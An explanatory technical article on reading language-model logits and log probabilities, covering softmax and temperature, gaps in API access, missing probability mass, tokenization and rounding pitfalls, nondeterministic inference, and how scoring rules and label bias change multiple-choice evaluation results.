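# Using logit inspection to debug language models and detect biases in their predictions

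## What a logit is and what it can be compared with

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next. Most users see only the token the model writes. Logit inspection means reading the scores, which researchers and developers do to find faults that aren't visible in the finished text, such as an answer that scored barely higher than the alternative, or a tendency to choose option A regardless of its content.

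Logit inspection raises the questions of what we can learn from logits about a model's preferences and errors, and whether they show how the model reached its answer or only which answer it reached and by what margin. Simple arithmetic answers much of the first question, but it helps much less in explaining how the model reached its answer because of the way a model produces a logit.

### From text to scores

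GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In Calvin University's teaching notebook *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, students give it the five tokens of "This weekend I plan to" and get back a 5 by 50,257 grid of logits. Each row corresponds to one position in the text and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The last row scores the candidates for the token that would follow the whole phrase.

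The scores are computed from a running total that the model builds up layer by layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At each position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that at first encodes little more than which token is there. Some layers bring in information from earlier positions and others process what is already present, but all of them add their output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

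After the last layer, two operations turn the residual stream h into the list of logits z:

z = W_U norm(h)

The norm step puts the vector on a standard scale. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the classic version, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and many later models skip the subtraction. The unembedding matrix, W_U, holds one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the same two operations as the usual final step. Researchers can also apply them to the residual stream of an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit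 lens.

A logit is a sum because the residual stream is a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it as the sum of the contributions from every component in every layer, which is exact if the scale of the normalisation is held fixed. Many different sets of contributions can add up to the same logit, so we can read the scores correctly and still not know how the model arrived at them.

### From scores to probabilities

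Logits can be negative or larger than 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets, and T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and has read "The sky is".

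| Token | Logit | Probability | Log probability | Probability after adding 10 to every logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5 | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| grey | 4 | 0.27 | −1.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| green | 1 | 0.01 | −4.33 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. A logit of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, since only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logit for "blue" is 1 higher than the logit for "grey", so the odds of "blue" over "grey" are e to the power of 1, or about 2.7 to 1, whatever other tokens the vocabulary contains.

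Temperature divides the gaps between logits. At T = 0.5, a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2, and the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1. Changing the temperature makes the distribution steeper or flatter but keeps the tokens in the same order.

The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise. In the table, the log probabilities of "blue" and "grey" differ by exactly 1, as their logits do, because each log probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. Many commercial interfaces return log probabilities but not logits, often for only a few top tokens. A user can still recover the logit difference between any two of those tokens by subtracting their log probabilities.

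### What the gaps mean

Within one prediction, only differences between logits are meaningful. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most as a measure of how the output changes when they replace parts of a model's internal state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measured this difference on sentences containing two names, one of which was the correct next word. On average, the correct name's logit was about 3.5 higher, which makes that name about 33 times as probable as the other.

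The same gap in logits can correspond to a large or small change in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the token started. A token at 0.2% climbs to about 1.5%, while a token at 30% climbs to about 76%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to its logit, even though the probability rises by less than 1 percentage point. Anyone who looks only at probabilities will miss large logit changes at both ends of the scale.

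(Statisticians use the word "logit" for the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of an event against everything else. A language model's logit is not that quantity, though the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between those two.)

A logit difference doesn't show which token moved. If the lead of "blue" over "grey" grows from 1 to 2, "blue" may have risen or "grey" may have fallen, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well. Comparing raw logits from two different prompts is riskier, because nothing fixes the baseline from one prediction to the next. Comparing them across models is riskier still, because different models often have different absolute logit scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes. A logit of 13 in one model and 9 in another therefore supports no conclusion. Log probabilities and logit differences can be compared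 across prompts and models, because a gap of 1 between two tokens always means odds of 2.7 to 1.

A logit gap compares two tokens, while entropy describes the whole distribution. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.93 bits out of a possible 1.58, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.53 bits. Real predictions vary widely in how concentrated they are. In the Calvin University notebook, GPT-2's most likely next token after "This weekend I plan to" is "go" at 5.8%, followed by "take" at 5.3%. After "To be or not to", "be" has a probability of 96.4%, and every other token is below 0.5%.

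High entropy doesn't always mean that a model is uncertain about the facts. A sentence about the weekend can continue in many good ways, and a model can also spread its probability over several spellings of the same answer. Averaging entropy over whole replies can also be uninformative. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) averaged entropy over up to 128 tokens of each reply to compare training methods on a Llama model, and found modest differences that varied across benchmarks.

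### Three meanings of "bias"

People who inspect logits usually say they are looking for bias, a word with three meanings in this field. It can mean a preference that ignores content, as when a model favours the option marked "A" whatever that option says. A preference of this kind for an answer's label or position is usually called label bias. Bias can also mean a social or political association, such as giving "he" a higher probability than "she" after a sentence about a surgeon. In the mathematics of neural networks, a bias is a number that the network adds, like the intercept of a straight line. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has separate entries for prejudice and for the additive term, each with a warning not to confuse the two.

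The two meanings of "bias" are different but related, because an additive term can make a model prefer a token regardless of the text. If a network adds 1 to the logit of "grey" in every prediction, the odds of "grey" against any other token rise by a factor of about 2.7. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. One bias parameter in the final stage of these models raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. This often helps, since common words are more likely to appear, but it also tilts a comparison between a common and a rare word toward the common one before the prompt has any influence.

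### Cats, dogs, birds and bears

In the most common misreading of logits, the formulas are correct. When Google launched its Gemma family of open models in 2024, Google engineer Oscar Wahltinez published a tutorial on reading the models' token scores. In one example, he asked a model whether cats or dogs are better. He then applied softmax to the logits of only two tokens, "Cats" and "Dogs", which gave 0.98 for "Cats" and 0.02 for "Dogs".

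Softmax over two tokens always gives two numbers that sum to 1, however unlikely both tokens are, so 0.98 for "Cats" and 0.02 for "Dogs" doesn't show that Gemma prefers cats. The output would have been the same if the model had given "Cats" a probability of 54 in a million and "Dogs" one in a million. Wahltinez then used the same prompt to compare "Birds" with "Bears", neither of which is in the question, and got 0.83 against 0.17. Wahltinez notes that neither token may be at all likely, and that the most one can claim is a slight lean towards one token over the other.

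In the tutorial, Gemma's logits after "Roses are red, violets are" were 13.80 for "blue" and 6.79 for "purple", a gap of about 7, which gives odds of roughly 1,100 to 1. Comparing only these two words should have preserved those odds, but it gave probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008, or about 125 to 1. The likely explanation is that Gemma's vocabulary has separate tokens for "blue" with and without a leading space. The ranked list showed the tokens with the space, which are the natural ones in mid-sentence, while the two-word comparison used the ones without it. The tutorial compared "Cats" and "Dogs" in the same way, so the 0.98 from that comparison may well describe two tokens that Gemma would hardly ever write at that point.

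The remedy is to report the combined probability of the compared tokens. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI and scored the reply by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. He summed the probabilities of each answer's spellings with and without a leading space, and excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if the two answers' combined probability was below 30%. When he asked two Gemma 3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants to judge negated statements as true or false, the combined probability was below that threshold in both, at 18% and 25%.

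### Base models, post-trained models and chains of thought

Those two were base models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and converses. Developers typically train it first to imitate example dialogues, then to produce the replies that people or automatic checks rate more highly.

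Post-training changes how widely a model spreads probability across tokens, as well as which tokens it ranks highest. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that it lowers entropy, but that the tuned models also assign less probability to human-written text, and that entropy in the largest of them is too low. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 replies per prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The two fully post-trained assistants retained 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. A probability of 0.98 from a post-trained model is therefore partly a product of its post-training, and is weaker evidence of a strong preference than the same probability from its base model.

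Many post-trained models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. In these models, the most informative scores are usually in the reasoning, because it has usually stated the answer already and the last token is close to a copy. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) measured an average entropy at the answer of 0.054 bits for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 0.001 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1. The entropy would be just as low if the reasoning had gone wrong, so these figures are not evidence of near-perfect confidence.

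One way to avoid this is to insert an empty block of reasoning, as Laubrock did with the reasoning models in his study. The model then answers at once, and its uncertainty is still visible in the scores. But these scores come from the model answering without reasoning, which often makes it less accurate. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Olmo models' reasoning the same way, accuracy fell by 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems and by 32% on geometry.

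## Getting the scores out of a model and checking them

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (weights), and read the logit of every token in its vocabulary for any text. If a company keeps its weights private, researchers can only query the model through the company's interface, which returns at most a short list of log probabilities.

Some software for running open models hides the raw logits too. By default, vLLM, a popular program that serves many requests at once, returns log probabilities for the tokens the model writes but no logits, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to obtain the logits of LLM*. The log probabilities are enough to calculate logit differences. Running the model directly, as students do with GPT-2 in the Calvin University notebook, gives the full list of logits.

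### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI once encouraged developers to use log probabilities, but its reasoning models restrict or don't support them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial it has since archived, described an option that returned the log probability of every token in the reply and up to five alternatives at each position. The company later raised that limit to 20. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts requests for log probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and the original GPT-5 models return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the log-probability parameters, which the GPT-6.2 models don't support, and to switch from reasoning effort "none" to "low".

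Anthropic's Claude models don't return log probabilities either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface and passes them to Claude. The layer ignores any request for log probabilities and returns that field empty, without an error message.

Access to log probabilities from Google's Gemini models has changed more than once. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token. By October, users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* were reporting that the feature had disappeared from Gemini 2.5 without notice. In spring 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported the same for previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*,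 a developer, J_Kvt, asked Google whether this was a bug. The reply, in August 2026, was that the models were working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Neither Google's reply nor OpenAI's guides give a reason. Secrecy is a plausible one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have used log probabilities to recover hidden prompts and the size of a model's internal vectors.

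Other providers were more open, at least in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. An endpoint is one provider's copy of one model. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when requested, with 5, 8 or 20 per position depending on the provider. The 164 included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

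A request can succeed without returning any scores. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and found that one way of requesting log probabilities returned a normal reply without them. Asking GPT-5.2 for two or more alternatives produced a server error. Code that collects scores should therefore check that the log probability field isn't empty. Researchers should also save the complete responses, because they may not be able to repeat the test a month later.

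### Missing probability

A list of the top 5 or 20 tokens leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The total probability of the omitted tokens is the missing mass. If the listed probabilities sum to 0.70 and an analyst rescales them to sum to 1, a token with a probability of 0.35 appears to have 0.50.

*logprobe*, a tool that checks log probabilities for faults, includes an example in which five possible greetings have a combined probability of about 0.80. The last column shows the effect of rescaling.

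| Token | Log probability | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | 0.607 | 0.761 |
| Hi | −2.00 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| Hey | −3.50 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| Greetings | −4.10 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Good | −4.80 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 0.797 | 1.000 |

"Hello" is about 4.5 times as likely as "Hi" in both columns, so rescaling doesn't change logit differences. But it inflates the probabilities of the listed tokens and makes entropy too low, because it treats the omitted tokens as impossible. The size of the error depends on the model and the length of the list. In logprobe's tests, the top 20 tokens left out 1.15% of the probability on average in a piece of creative writing by GPT-4o-mini. The top 5 left out 30% in a short text scored by GPT-2, and more than half at two of its nine positions.

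Missing probability mass is most misleading when the amount missing differs between the cases being compared. If "nurse" has a probability of 0.35 after both a sentence about a woman and one about a man, but the probabilities in the first list add up to 0.70 and those in the second to 0.95, rescaling each list to sum to 1 changes the two equal probabilities to 0.50 and 0.37. The difference looks like a gender bias.

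A token missing from the list is at most as likely as the last token on it. Chauvin and colleagues therefore give missing tokens the lowest log probability on the list. Any greeting missing from the table has a probability of at most 0.008, so "Hello" is at least 74 times as likely. That ratio is a lower limit rather than a measurement, and a researcher who averages such figures should say how many of them were limits.

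Some interfaces fill the gap with a placeholder. In OpenAI's Java library, −9999.0 stands for a token outside the top 20, according to the documentation entry for *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. In March 2025, users in the thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses* found this value on ordinary brackets and colons in GPT-4o replies. A single −9999 in a 200-token reply lowers the average log probability by about 50, enough to make a fluent reply score like gibberish.

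### The wrong prompt and the wrong token

Even a complete set of scores can mislead if the next token isn't the start of the assistant's answer. A post-trained model has learned from dialogues in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each model family has its own template. If the researcher leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model scores continuations of the user's message, and "Yes" may get a low score only because users seldom write it there. Some templates for reasoning models also open a block of reasoning, so the next token is part of the reasoning.

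These mistakes produce no error message. The best way to find them is to convert the model's input token IDs back into text and read it, then look at the ten highest-scoring tokens. If those tokens don't look like ways to begin a reply, the prompt is probably wrong.

Spaces cause a similar problem. Many tests of language models end a multiple-choice question with "Answer:" and compare the scores of the letters A to D. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has separate tokens for "D" (35) and "D" with a space in front (423). Some researchers put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter, while others end the prompt at the colon and score the letter with the space in front.

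*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions from 57 fields, all 15 scored between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The choice also changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was not part of the letter's token, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% when it was. The largest effect was on another test, HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11%.

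The convention also affects calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Using the right token cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, but the gap stayed at about 20 points for the post-trained version, which remained overconfident. These figures come from probabilities rescaled to cover only the answer letters, so they have the same weakness as the comparison between "Cats" and "Dogs".

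The results are probably better because tokenizers normally attach the space to the letter, so that form follows a colon far more often in the training data. The safest procedure is to tokenize the prompt and answer together and check which token results. When several spellings are possible at the same position, researchers can add their probabilities, as Laubrock did.

### Scores before and after sampling settings

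Software can report scores from before or after it applies the user's sampling settings. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, vLLM calculates log probabilities from the model's raw output, so changing the temperature doesn't alter them. vLLM also has "processed" modes, which report the scores after applying temperature and two common filters, top-k and top-p. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

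In the "The sky is" example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps "blue" and "grey" and removes "green". Processed scores would then give "green" a probability of zero, though the model gave it 1%. Processed scores reflect the probabilities used to generate the text that users receive, but raw scores are better for studying the model itself. A researcher can also apply any temperature to raw scores afterwards.

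### Rounding, and what it reveals

Log probabilities often have six or more decimal places, which can make them look more precise than they are. To save memory and time, many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction. The numbers it can represent get further apart as they get larger: they are 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32.

If two tokens should have logits of 20.05 and 19.95, bfloat16 rounds both to 20, turning a real difference into a tie. If they should have 20.07 and 20.05, it rounds the first up to 20.125 and the second down to 20, which changes the odds from 1.02 to 1 to 1.13 to 1. Converting the finished logits to a 32-bit format doesn't restore the lost information. With open weights, the remedy is to run the model, or at least its final step, in 32 bits. Otherwise, a gap of one rounding step on a single prompt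 shouldn't count as evidence of a preference.

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this rounding to work out which number format a commercial model uses. Every log probability in a list equals a logit minus the same unknown constant. Bfloat16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer can try each one as the first logit, and each guess implies a value for the constant. Adding that constant to the other 19 log probabilities gives 19 supposed logits. If bfloat16 can represent all of them, allowing for tiny errors in the arithmetic, the model's logits are almost certainly in that format, because a wrong guess would hardly ever pass all 19 tests by luck. The same procedure works for 8-bit formats and the other common 16-bit format, and if none fits, the logits are probably in 32 bits.

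Zhang and colleagues found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and bfloat16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A researcher comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o should therefore expect exact ties and stepped gaps in the newer model's scores that come from the number format rather than the model's preferences. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and the rest of the model may use a different one.

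### Why identical requests get different scores

Rounding also makes scores vary from one request to the next, because it makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

Graphics chips run thousands of calculations in parallel, and these can finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that this isn't the main reason a model's scores vary between identical runs, though many engineers used to think it was. The same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and the usual calculations for generating text don't depend on which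 part finishes first.

A user who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different logits, mainly because of other users' traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to make full use of the chip. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always writes its highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The two continuations must have had almost equal scores at that point, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. Different replies at temperature 0 can therefore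 come from nearly identical logits.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips alters replies, as changing the batch size does. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought that follows. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, and the log probability of each candidate token fluctuated around an average.

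Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. The fix slowed generation, which went from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode that the developers of SGLang, another program for running open models, based on this work. Repeatable scores still contain the same rounding errors on every run.

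Users of a commercial interface can't change its software, but they can send the same request many times and average the results. Chauvin and colleagues use the same method to monitor deployed models for changes.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

When an interface returns no scores, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 900 of 1,000 replies say "blue" and 100 say "grey", the estimated odds are 9 to 1, which is a logit difference of 2.2. The standard error is the square root of 1/900 + 1/100, or about 0.11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.4. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating probabilities from a model's output this way to extend its test of whether one model derives from another.

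Counting works poorly for rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies. If an answer doesn't appear in n replies, a researcher can claim with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study outputs too rare for random sampling to find. One of their methods searches for inputs that produce the output and then corrects for having searched.

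The counts also depend on settings that the researcher may not control. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p value other than 0.99, according to Anthropic's compatibility page. A top-p of 0.99 can remove a token with a probability of 0.5%, and that token will then never appear, however many samples the researcher draws.

When a model reasons before answering, the share of replies that say "blue" is an average over many different chains of thought. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that users can't turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5. This share is a better guide to what users will see than the score of a first token, but it is a different quantity, so researchers shouldn't compare it with first-token scores from another model. Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject prefilling, where the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply.

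Watermarking added a further complication in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is replacing the usual random numbers used to choose Claude's words with numbers generated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Repeated requests with the same prompt may share those preceding words, so their answers may not be independent, and 1,000 replies may contain less information than the standard error formula assumes. Changing the last few words of the prompt is one way to test for this, although the new wording can also change the model's answer.

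### Checks before using the scores

1. **Total mass.** Convert the log probabilities at each position to probabilities and add them up. A total clearly above 1, or any positive log probability, means that the numbers are probably raw logits. logprobe caught one such file because the token "quick" had a supposed log probability of 4.28. If the total is well below 1, report it next to the result.
2. **Repeat noise.** Send the same request at least 20 times, at different hours so that the server's load varies, and calculate the standard deviation of the logit difference. Treat a gap smaller than twice that figure as a tie.
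3. **Agreement with sampled frequencies.** Generate 1,000 replies at temperature 1 with the filters off. A first token with a reported probability of 0.30 should begin between about 270 and 330 of them. A larger discrepancy points to processed scores, a hidden filter or a difference between the two prompts.
4. **No scores available.** Estimate the probabilities from repeated samples, and report the number of samples, the margin of error, the sampling settings and whether the model reasoned before it answered.

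## Turning token scores into the model's answer

A researcher who has reliable token scores still needs a rule for turning them into an answer. The options in a question differ in length and wording, and the model could begin its reply in many ways that match none of them. Two common rules can give accuracies more than 20 percentage points apart on the same model and questions.

### Scoring a letter or a whole answer

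In first-token scoring, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the researcher takes the letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. In sequence scoring, the researcher adds each candidate answer to the prompt in turn and sums the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | question) = Σ_j log P(token_j | question, earlier answer tokens)

In sequence scoring, the model scores each answer option instead of writing an answer. The prompt usually contains only the question, so the model scores "iron" as the material of Earth's core without seeing that "magma" is another option. Such a prompt doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", because its meaning depends on the other options.

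*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, compares two rules, scoring the option's letter and scoring the whole answer, on 15 models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with whole answers. The eight weakest models did no better than guessing with letters but beat chance with whole answers. Weak models haven't yet learned that a letter can stand for an option. OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, began to learn this after about 400 billion tokens of training, so its developers would have seen almost no progress in its letter scores on MMLU before then.

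Published results don't always include the rule used to turn token scores into an answer. Meta reported 78.6% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 3 8B, based on the model's scores for the answer letters. A public leaderboard listed 60.2% for the same model under the same test name, but used its scores for the whole answers.

### How length changes the winner

Sequence scoring needs a further decision about length. Suppose answer A has two tokens and answer B has four.

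| Answer | Tokens | Log probability of each token | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 4 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

A ranks higher by the sum, but B ranks higher by the mean. The sum measures how likely the model is to write each exact text, which is 13.5% for A and 9.1% for B. Every extra token lowers the sum, so short answers have an advantage unrelated to the question. The mean removes that advantage but can favor answers padded with predictable tokens. If A had a third, almost certain token with a log probability of −0.01, its mean would rise from −1.0 to −0.67 even though its total probability would fall slightly.

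Dividing by the number of characters is a common alternative, because a character count doesn't depend on how a particular model's tokenizer splits words. In this example, B wins if it has more than 1.2 times as many characters as A. If A has 10 characters and B has 11, A wins with a score of −0.200 per character against −0.218. If B has 20 characters instead, B wins with −0.120 against −0.200.

The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, reports accuracy based on summed log probabilities as "acc" and accuracy after dividing each sum by the answer's length in bytes as "acc_norm". According to *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, byte and character counts are nearly the same in English. Dividing by length can also introduce a bias. If "yes" and "no" both have a log probability of −1.2, dividing by characters gives −0.4 for "yes" and −0.6 for "no", which favors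 "yes". Gu and colleagues noticed that this bias slightly improved some models' scores on a set of yes-or-no questions.

No theory establishes which rule is most accurate. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that averaging per character often beat averaging per token on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. However, models trained to write the answer letter often did better with the per-token average.

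### Correcting for common answers

An answer's score depends on its wording as well as its length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) includes a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get the highest score. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition because different wordings of the same idea share a limited amount of probability.

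Their correction subtracts the log probability that the answer has without the question, after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:":

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose "puddle" scores −7 after the question and −8 after the neutral prompt, while "whirlpool bath" scores −9 and −15. The raw score for "puddle" is higher by 2. Subtracting the neutral-prompt scores gives corrected scores of +1 for "puddle" and +6 for "whirlpool bath", because the question made "whirlpool bath" much more likely than it usually is.

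Holtzman and colleagues tried the rules on the largest GPT-3 model. Each of the three won at least one of these four tests.

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

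Higher accuracy after the correction doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the problem. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated the most harm this competition could do. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other text. Even if synonyms of "puddle" accounted for all of that 0.10, their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. In general, competition can't have changed the answer if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

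When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. The correction generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. It also penalises an answer that is right for many questions, because that answer is likely after the neutral prompt too. The correction is now used mainly in tests of base models that don't see the options. OLMES prescribes it for three of its ten benchmarks, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to the same three.

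These choices can determine which training data a developer buys or builds. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different text collection, under two reasonable setups. One setup scored whole answers and the other scored answer letters, and the two also combined the results differently. The setups ranked the collections in largely opposite orders, and the collection that ranked first under one ranked last under the other.

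### When the first token isn't the answer

First-token scoring assumes that the model's response will begin with an option letter, but post-trained models often start with "Sure" or a refusal instead. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures how often the highest-scoring letter differs from the option the model chooses in its written answer.

They tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, and asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They let the models write full replies, and a trained classifier identified the option the model chose in each reply. For the survey questions, they trained the classifier on replies they had labelled by hand, and it was right 99% of the time.

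On the opinion questions, the highest-scoring letter did not match the written reply in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain part of the mismatch, because one letter still scores highest when the model declines to answer in writing. The 7B model refused about half the opinion questions. The results on MMLU were as follows.

| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy by reply | Accuracy by first token |
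|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mistral 7B v0.1 has almost the same accuracy by either method, yet the methods disagree on about one question in seven. Similar overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that first-token scores identify which questions a model gets wrong.

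The prompt affected the highest-scoring letter more than the written answer. When the prompt included a sample question with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's highest-scoring letter was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, so the content of the answers can't explain the 85%, which is an extreme case of label bias. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less from one shuffle to the next than the highest-scoring letters did.

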